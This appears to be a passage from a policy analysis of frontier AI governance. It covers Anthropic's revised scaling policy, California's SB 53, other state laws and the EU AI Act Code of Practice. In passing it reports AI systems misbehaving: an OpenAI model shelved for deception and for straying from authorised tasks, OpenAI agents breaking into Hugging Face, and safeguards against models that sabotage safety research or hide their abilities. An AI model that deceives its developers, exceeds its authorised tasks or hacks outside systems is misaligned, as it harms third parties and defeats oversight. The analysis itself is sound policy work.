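| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

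The table leaves out the situation that seems most likely, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in that situation. A single competitor without a strong safety argument releases it from the second promise, however careful the rest are. Anthropic is also not bound when it is unsure, because each promise requires clear or strong evidence about companies that keep their best models and security arrangements secret. It acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Karnofsky doesn't expect much from these promises, which he thinks signal intentions more than they solve a coordination problem. He opposed a stricter version in which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that rivals were being careful.

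Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's new policy changes the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors adopt strong ones, or if it has a clear lead.

This matters even if the condition stays the same. Suppose two developers would both prefer to be careful together, and each has promised to copy the other. If both begin with strong safeguards, neither has a reason to drop them, but if both begin without them, each can wait indefinitely for the other without breaking its promise. Fudenberg and Koh similarly found that at intermediate levels of danger, firms might race or hold back depending on what they expected of each other. Anthropic's new policy gives rivals less reason to expect restraint than its old one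 did.

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February, without changing the three promises. In April it stated more clearly that it may pause even when none of them applies, and it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it began requiring itself to disclose when it removes material from the public version of a report, which it already did in practice. It also now gives the complete report to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance. The July policy, version 3.4, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

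### Karnofsky's case

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic should have made the change even if the lack of regulation had surprised nobody. He wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain", because burdensome measures with small benefits take staff away from more useful work and tempt them to follow the letter of a rule instead of its purpose. He says such measures can also turn people against safety policies in general.

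He says the old policy did this to some extent. It pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to jailbreak, which he counts as a partial success. In security, it focused effort on protecting model weights, and he worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He thinks the most useful goals are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner goes faster over five kilometres by aiming for a personal best than by aiming for the world record.

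More troublingly, the policy could distort the company's own judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down. That would have hurt the company badly and, Karnofsky thinks, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards would be good enough. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Economists have found the same problem with requiring firms to report their own breaches, because a heavier fine gives a firm less reason to be honest. A promise to pause works like a heavy fine, since it would hurt the company, and the company itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold.

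Karnofsky sees little to gain from one company slowing down alone, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity to catch up. He also doesn't think a pause would alarm governments into acting, because there may be a long period when a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone that they are dangerous. A developer that paused then would look deluded, and would have less influence later because it had fallen behind. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but he doesn't trust anyone to specify them in advance.

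This argument seems strongest against the particular promise Anthropic made. Nobody had worked out what the higher safeguards would be, and the company had little prospect of meeting them without stopping. It doesn't follow that every unconditional promise is a mistake. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or to getting the board's approval before releasing a model above a certain capability. Those promises would be a small burden even if every rival defected, so Karnofsky's objection to the old policy hardly applies to them.

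### People who relied on the promise

One reply to Karnofsky is that people had relied on the old policy. Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and version 2 had a broad exception in a footnote, but many people took it as a binding promise to pause. Karnofsky concedes that this impression was easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct the impression and has lost some people's trust.

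Anthropic also benefited from its reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He offers this as evidence for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices so as not to lose recruits. But employees who choose a company because of a promise have a complaint if the company later drops it, even for good reasons. Supporters who argued against regulation because they thought companies would restrain themselves may have a similar complaint.

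Another objection is that a commitment a company can revise at will isn't a commitment. Karnofsky answers that revising this one was slow and difficult, taking a year from when he first pushed for the change in February 2025. He would like some friction to remain, but less than before. That fairly describes how company policies work, but it means outsiders are relying on friction inside Anthropic that they can't see. Version 3.4 does provide for anonymous reports of breaches and an outside review about once a year. The reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe, and the company pays for the work.

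Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They think the last was best, and that using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to play down the risk it was adding. Their view of the new policy was "rather negative" at first, but became more positive because of the added transparency, especially about models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that the company evaluates itself and that other developers will copy the weaker promises without publishing risk reports.

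Critics also object that Karnofsky treats the lack of political support for strict regulation as a fact to which Anthropic has to adapt. One reader replied that this shirks responsibility, since the company's leaders help to determine what regulation is possible. A legislator who hears that even the most safety-minded developer won't slow down alone might conclude that a law is necessary, or that the dangers can't be very serious. Karnofsky recognises both possibilities and thinks the policy is at least truthful in showing legislators that companies can't solve the problem by themselves. But if they can't, then, as Williams and Freund argue, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay partly answers them by proposing legislation to require outside auditing and limit the pace of development.

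### Whether a conditional promise rewards defection

In economics, "moral hazard" is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears some of the consequences. Critics of safety commitments that depend on what rivals do raise a version of this worry. If careful developers announce that they will relax their standards when rivals defect, a defector no longer stands out as the only reckless company and faces less pressure to change.

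In a race for a single prize, however, a conditional promise can also make defection less attractive. In the short race modelled by Han and colleagues, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If both developers are safe, each expects half the prize.

| How the rival responds to defection | What the defector expects |
|---|---|
| The rival stays safe whatever happens | 0.75 |
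| The rival also abandons safety | 0.375 |

A developer that promises to be safe no matter what gives its rival a reason to drop its own safety standards and overtake it. Threatening to respond in kind removes that reason, but only if the developer would notice quickly that its rival had dropped its standards, and the rival knows this. When the threat fails, there are two unsafe developers instead of one, and the public faces a greater danger than if the careful developer had stayed safe.

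This defence fits the old kind of escape clause better than Anthropic's new policy. A developer can threaten to withdraw only the safeguards it has, and Anthropic now promises only the weaker ones unconditionally. A rival that wants Anthropic to adopt the stronger ones has to adopt them itself first, prove that it has done so, and wait for every other competitor with a comparable AI model to do the same. Under the model's payoffs, a developer that is safe while its rival races gets nothing.

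Conditional promises also affect what a developer wants to find out. Under the old clause, Anthropic had to establish that a rival had fallen short before it could relax. Under the new appendix, it has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals, so it benefits commercially from never getting that evidence. The promises would have little force unless someone other than Anthropic collected and published the evidence.

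### The threshold in November 2026

On 10 November, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the new policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Either of two conditions is enough to meet the threshold. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which Anthropic says it has met, is that the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with AI plausibly responsible for a large part of the increase.

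Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If models normally become nine times as good in a year, on a measure that combines computing power with better methods, they would become 81 times as good at the doubled rate. Doubling the rate takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort doesn't usually produce twice the progress.

Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that it makes sense to count expectations because, by the time a test shows that progress has sped up, the research behind the tested models is already finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. But expectations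 are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has not published the forecasts or identified the future models.

Anthropic had come close to the threshold before. In August it estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

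According to Karnofsky, a decision like the one in November would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down under the old policy. The new policy instead requires it to carry out the plans in the middle column of the earlier table, and it may have to submit its risk reports to outside review. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications. It is unclear whether the promises about competitors now apply, because they concern highly capable models, and Anthropic doesn't consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be one. Even if it develops one soon, it would have to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors with similar models can make a strong case for their safety.

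The announcement gives Karnofsky's argument some support. He predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about crossing a threshold once it had removed the severe consequences, and Anthropic announced this crossing without waiting for proof. But companies selling shares can also face lawsuits if they hide important risks, so Anthropic may have had little choice. The Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning Anthropic for a reckless race towards AI that improves itself. When a company can cross a threshold without slowing down, announcing the crossing still warns the public but no longer protects them by itself.

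### What companies have given up alone

Karnofsky doesn't believe that a policy like Anthropic's will make any frontier developer unilaterally slow down by much. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the stronger claim, which people sometimes make, that no company will make sacrifices for safety unless its rivals do too.

OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. On 28 September Reuters reported that the company had shelved it, and Saachi Jain, who leads its safety work, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. No agreement with rivals required OpenAI to hold it back, and the White House accord came a day later. OpenAI gave up the sales while its competitors remained free to release models.

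OpenAI's sacrifice was limited, though, because it could keep training other models, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had selfish reasons for caution. Customers don't want a model that deceives them, and after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had reason to fear what another badly behaved model might do. The decision shows that a developer may make a sacrifice for safety even if its rivals don't, when the delay is short and the safeguard also improves the product. Security strong enough to keep out a determined state could take years to build and would benefit customers much less.

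Anthropic says it has made sacrifices too. Amodei writes that it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. It also committed to bringing in outside evaluators with employee-like access, without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training. These sacrifices are hard to measure from outside, and Amodei's theory of a race to the top implies that Anthropic regains part of what it gives up, because good practices attract staff and customers.

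Amodei goes further in one sentence of the essay. He believes that AI can be built safely, but he writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is an unconditional promise of the kind that Anthropic removed from its policy in February, since it doesn't depend on what rivals do. It does depend on Anthropic's leaders coming to believe something very damaging to their own company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei also doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

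## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause because the promise was a company policy that no law enforced. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't. The developer still decides most of what it promises in the framework. The legislature passed SB 53 after the governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

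### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) in training. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could help cause a catastrophe and take reasonable care to prevent one. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

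Several of these duties had no clear test. An early version of the bill also made developers certify under penalty of perjury that certain models were safe. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the necessary certainty was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the requirements were "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models with over $100 million in computing costs. Both had a point, since a company that spends $100 million on a model can afford to test it thoroughly, but the tests can't prove that the model is safe.

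Legislators also kept shrinking the body that would oversee developers. The mid-2024 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division that could fund itself by charging developers fees. In August the legislature dropped the division and kept only a board to issue guidance, set thresholds and regulate audits, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*.

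An early version of the bill set the maximum penalty at 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to CalChamber. The final bill based the percentages on the cost of the computing power, so a developer that had spent $100 million on it would have risked $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could have sought those sums only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

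Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in high-risk settings. He then appointed a group of experts to advise on the issue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group published, based its principles on "trust but verify".

### What the state can check

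Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its framework how it deals with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must publish a report on its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if danger is imminent. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for these documents and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks.

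An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter, as the table shows.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe | Publish a safety protocol and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Large developers, with revenue above $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million |
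| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None required |
| Largest penalty on a developer | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who can update the coverage | A state agency, with the board's approval | Attorney general | Legislature |

Most of the duties in the last column are easier to check than a duty to take reasonable care. An official can check a company's website to see whether it has published a framework, without knowing whether its models are safe.

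*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Legislators who wanted an enforceable law could have agreed with lobbyists about removing vague duties. But removing the audits made SB 53 harder to enforce, so a wish to limit the law to what the state could enforce can't explain that change.

Without audits, California has few ways to find out whether a developer follows its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI regulation, also quotes Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough".

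Late amendments to the law also narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The amendments removed contractors, and the special protections now mainly cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A programmer on another team who learned that the company had skipped a safety test might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. CalChamber and two other business groups considered that law sufficient, since it already protects employees who report illegal acts. They may be right about a clear breach, but an employee who only suspects one takes a bigger risk.

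### What enforcement costs the state

Legislative analysts estimated the costs of both versions of SB 53. The state's Legislative Analyst and its Department of Finance also estimated the cost of a much stronger regulator that a proposed ballot initiative would have created.

| Proposal | Estimated yearly cost to the state |
|---|---|
| SB 53 in July 2025 | $2 million for the Department of Justice |
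| SB 53 in its final form | Perhaps low millions for the Office of Emergency Services, hundreds of thousands for the Department of Technology, and at least low hundreds of thousands for the Department of Justice if it hires staff to sue |
| A commission that can delay more capable AI | Tens of millions |

The $2 million would have paid for outside consultants and eight staff, including lawyers, analysts and IT specialists. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the Department of Justice couldn't do the work without this money. In the final bill, the Office of Emergency Services took over the incident reports and much of the cost. The legislature therefore probably saved the state little by dropping the audits. They would not have started until 2030, and most of the saving went to developers, who would have paid for them.

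Taxpayers fund almost all work under SB 53. The ballot initiative would have charged developers up to 0.5 per cent of their California revenue each year, or in some cases an amount based on their research spending, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). The initiative's commission could have carried out audits, issued emergency orders and fined companies up to 20 per cent of their California revenue. Executives who deliberately broke certain rules could have faced two to six years in prison.

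A regulator that judges the safety of AI systems might thus cost about ten times as much as one that mostly collects documents. That would be tens of millions of dollars a year, which is still less than the cost of training a single model covered by SB 1047. California could afford more enforcement than it funded, particularly if developers paid for it.

### How a developer can comply by promising less

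The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish or submit a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement about its risks, or failing to follow its own framework. False or misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation but can't exceed $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Scaling the penalty to the violation has little effect when the cap is this low, as in the earlier illustration of a capped fine.

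Business groups still called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it, but the legislature did not grant this. The grace period would have protected developers that made honest mistakes, but it would also have let others put off complying until someone caught them.

Under the duty to follow one's own framework, the same conduct can be legal for one developer and illegal for another. If two developers release similar models without outside testing, and only one had promised that testing, only that one has broken the law. A developer can therefore avoid penalties either by doing more or by promising less.

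An example with invented figures shows how this affects the best penalty. Developers decide whether to promise a safeguard before they learn its cost, which is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $10 million. A promise also reassures customers and officials, and its value to the developer ranges from nothing to $5 million, spread evenly across developers. A developer that makes the promise then provides the safeguard only if it costs less than *P*, the expected penalty for breaking the promise.

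A developer that makes a promise will pay for the safeguard or pay the penalty *P*, whichever costs less, so it expects to lose *P* − *P*²/20 (with amounts in millions of dollars). A promise is worth more than this to a fraction (1 − *P*/10)² of developers, and they keep a fraction *P*/10 of their promises.

| Expected penalty | Developers that promise | Promises kept | Developers that provide the safeguard | The same, if the law made everyone promise |
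|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 81% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| $3 million | 49% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| $6 million | 16% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| $10 million | 0% | – | 0% | 100% |

Raising the penalty improves safety up to about $3.3 million, because developers keep more of their promises. Beyond that, it reduces safety, because too few developers are willing to promise anything. If the law set the promises, a larger penalty would always help. SB 53's maximum penalty puts it in the first row even if the state catches every violation, unless a court counts one broken promise as several violations. California could probably raise its penalties somewhat without doing harm, but very large penalties would work only if the state also set the promises.

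Real developers have other reasons to be careful, so their safeguards don't depend on the penalty alone. Some evidence suggests that they separate what they want to do from what they want the law to enforce. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy separate and voluntary. It weakened the voluntary policy two months later, but the law probably wasn't the main cause, because Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change before SB 53 passed.

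Developers can also revise a framework after publishing it, but SB 53 requires them to publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. This prevents a company from quietly abandoning a promise, which may be the law's most useful effect on promises that have become expensive to keep.

Anthropic supported the bill on similar grounds. It told legislators that most leading developers already followed practices like these, but that competition could give them growing reasons to cut back on safety and disclosure. A legal duty to disclose would reassure each developer that its rivals were disclosing too. But if developers already do most of what a standard requires, full compliance may not make their models much safer.

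### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The company's framework required safeguards in case such models deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

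OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in a safety report released with the model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this independence and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project argued that these couldn't settle the question, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on tests of independent work.

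The complaint shows that this form of enforcement is cheap but limited. A small organisation noticed the problem within days by comparing published documents, at no cost to the state. But outsiders could not examine the model's safeguards or repeat the internal assessment. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the public could not tell whether the state thought the complaint had merit.

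The case also shows how a developer can benefit from vague drafting. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if it was, OpenAI had written it and could have clarified it before the release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they interpreted safety frameworks the same way, developers would have less reason to leave them vague.

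### An incident that fell below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Many people had expected an AI safety law to cover this sort of event, but California concluded that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model must report it only if the model causes death or injury. Developers must also report catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that caused harm. Requiring harm makes a breach easier to prove, since an injury is easier to establish than an increase in risk, but the state may not learn about near misses.

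Wiener now says Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, including one in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. OpenAI might have disputed that the Hugging Face break-in qualified, but it could not have ruled it out merely because nobody was injured.

A group of 15 states instead demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Officials can exert a lot of pressure this way after a public incident, but not after one that a developer has kept secret, which is when a reporting law would be most useful.

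### Carnegie's assessment after a year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach behind SB 53. It argues that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave the public unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Because developers know most about their own models, the law lets them design the safeguards but requires them to disclose what they have done, and government bodies check their claims.

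In the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. Some hypothetical risks became real, which strengthened the case for gathering such evidence. But if the law's purpose is to produce evidence, it has a serious defect, because it did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Singer and colleagues recommend that California ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, build up its capacity to evaluate AI, and prepare for AI that can automate AI research. They also say that the state's early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will shape its approach for years.

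California also needs staff who can interpret what developers send it. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The state must compete with developers for these people. Two of the Carnegie report's writers have moved, one to the Office of Emergency Services and the other to Anthropic.

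### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she announced an agreement with the legislature to reduce these to $1 million and $3 million. California had also cut its largest penalty to a tenth of what its legislators first proposed. New York planned to oversee developers through a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, whereas California divided the work between emergency planners and state lawyers.

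*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. Fierce opposition led New York to drop a requirement for outside evaluation, much as California had. New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but it has no whistleblower protections, so it lacks one of the few ways to discover a breach.

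Illinois's law, SB 315, does require developers to use outside evaluators. A developer that operates in all three states would have to hire them for Illinois anyway. If officials in California and New York could see the evaluators' findings, those states could get some of the verification their own laws left out, at the developers' expense.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, recommends starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out inspectors or auditors, who can check whatever tests a developer currently uses.

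### Models below the threshold

A developer can also avoid most of SB 53's duties for a model that doesn't count as a frontier model. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

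These models may still be covered, because SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would cover the resulting model, even though neither stage crossed the threshold by itself. Kaplan's statement puts most of the Claude models outside SB 53 only if his totals include all of these stages.

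Even then, Anthropic would remain a large frontier developer, and would still need a safety framework, as long as it had trained or begun to train at least one model above the threshold. But the duties to publish a report on a new model and to disclose incidents apply only to frontier models. Anthropic could legally publish nothing about a model below the threshold, and the public would learn no more about it than if a covered developer had ignored its duties.

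The gap will widen as training methods improve. If the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, and SB 53 doesn't mention adding the large model's operations to the small one's total. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered such small models if they cost more than $5 million.

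Legislators foresaw that the threshold would become outdated. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its definition of a covered model every year. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, starting in 2027, and the legislature has to pass them. This protects developers from a regulator that might keep expanding its own powers, but the legislature may take a year or more to correct a threshold that new methods have made obsolete.

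The revenue threshold leaves another gap. CalChamber and its allies argued, as the governor's experts had, that a small company can build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Under SB 53, a developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must still publish a shorter report on a new model, but it doesn't need a framework. The revenue limit keeps the number of companies small enough for a few officials to watch, but it also means the state knows least about the developers with the least money for safety.

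So far developers have had little reason to stay below SB 53's computing threshold, because the law requires so little of those above it. A stricter law with the same threshold would give them more reason to do so.

California's legislators returned to these problems in December 2026, on the first day of their new session. One proposal, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in the major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Congress may prevent the state from enforcing such a law. A bipartisan draft would override state laws on model development for three years, although nobody has formally introduced it (Newsweek, 2026, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*). Until Congress decides, developers have some reason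 to delay spending on compliance with state rules that may not last.

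## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

California can sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but it has few ways to find out whether one has. The European Commission has more power to investigate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able, through its AI Office, to demand a developer's documents, test its models, order changes and impose fines. These powers come from the AI Act of 2024, which applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

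### Duties for the most capable models

The Act has two levels of duty. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^23 operations must meet transparency and copyright requirements. Above 10^25 operations, the EU currently treats a model as posing a "systemic risk", and its provider must also ensure the model is safe and secure. A systemic risk comes specifically from the most capable models, can spread widely, and could seriously harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

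The EU's higher threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model just below SB 53's threshold is well above the EU's. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold, as the think tank CSIS points out, so a developer can't rely on more efficient training to escape the rules.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. Developers of the most advanced models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but CSET notes that it is unclear what this means in practice. A developer could not have known from the Act alone whether it had done enough, and the AI Office would have had to argue in each case what the duties required. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign.

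### How a signatory shows that it complies

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a cycle. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each model, the signatory lists the risks, which must include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and the manipulation of large populations. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the results with limits it set in its framework, leaving a safety margin.

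If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the cycle before continuing to develop, sell or use the model. When it releases the model, it must normally give the Office a report that justifies the decision and states the conditions under which the justification would fail.

Some requirements are easy to check. A signatory must report a serious cyberattack that involves its model within five days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in to California, but it notified the EU under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

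Other requirements leave much to the company. A signatory must protect its models against malicious insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million. These outsiders are far weaker than the attacker in the draft SL5 standard. Signatories must also plan for any other attackers they expect, but each decides whether those include a foreign state. This keeps the minimum affordable for every signatory, but it may leave a model open to theft by those who could do the most with it.

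### Risks that rivals already pose

Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The Code does not let a developer accept more risk because a rival's model already poses it, though some companies' escape clauses do.

Two provisions do take other companies' models into account. Under the first, a signatory needn't follow the Code's security measures for a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The exemption seems reasonable, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is weaker than a freely available one. But a single open release can exempt many other developers' models, and more models become exempt as open models improve.

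The Code also allows fewer checks on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference can be a rival's model if the signatory knows enough about it, including its weights. But the signatory must have no reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, so the provision mainly avoids duplicated work.

The Code leaves a larger loophole by letting signatories set their own risk limits. A developer could try to define acceptable risk in terms of the danger its model adds to that from rivals' models. The Code doesn't expressly forbid this, but the developer would have to explain to the AI Office how it kept the overall risk acceptable. That at least puts the assessment before a body with legal powers, while OpenAI's clause on rivals leaves it to OpenAI.

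### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, plus xAI for one chapter. Many of the 21 are not frontier developers.

| Company | What it signed | How it must show compliance |
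|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | The whole Code | By following the Code |
| xAI | The safety and security chapter | By following that chapter, and by other adequate means for transparency and copyright |
| Meta | Nothing | By other adequate means throughout |

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. xAI criticized the chapters it didn't sign for "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also noted that no Chinese company was on the first list.

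Meta signed the White House accord, which has no penalties, but refused to sign the Code. The Act still applies to Meta, and the AI Office has the same powers over it as over a signatory. By not signing, Meta gives up what Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) calls "legal certainty", and has to make its own case that its methods satisfy the law.

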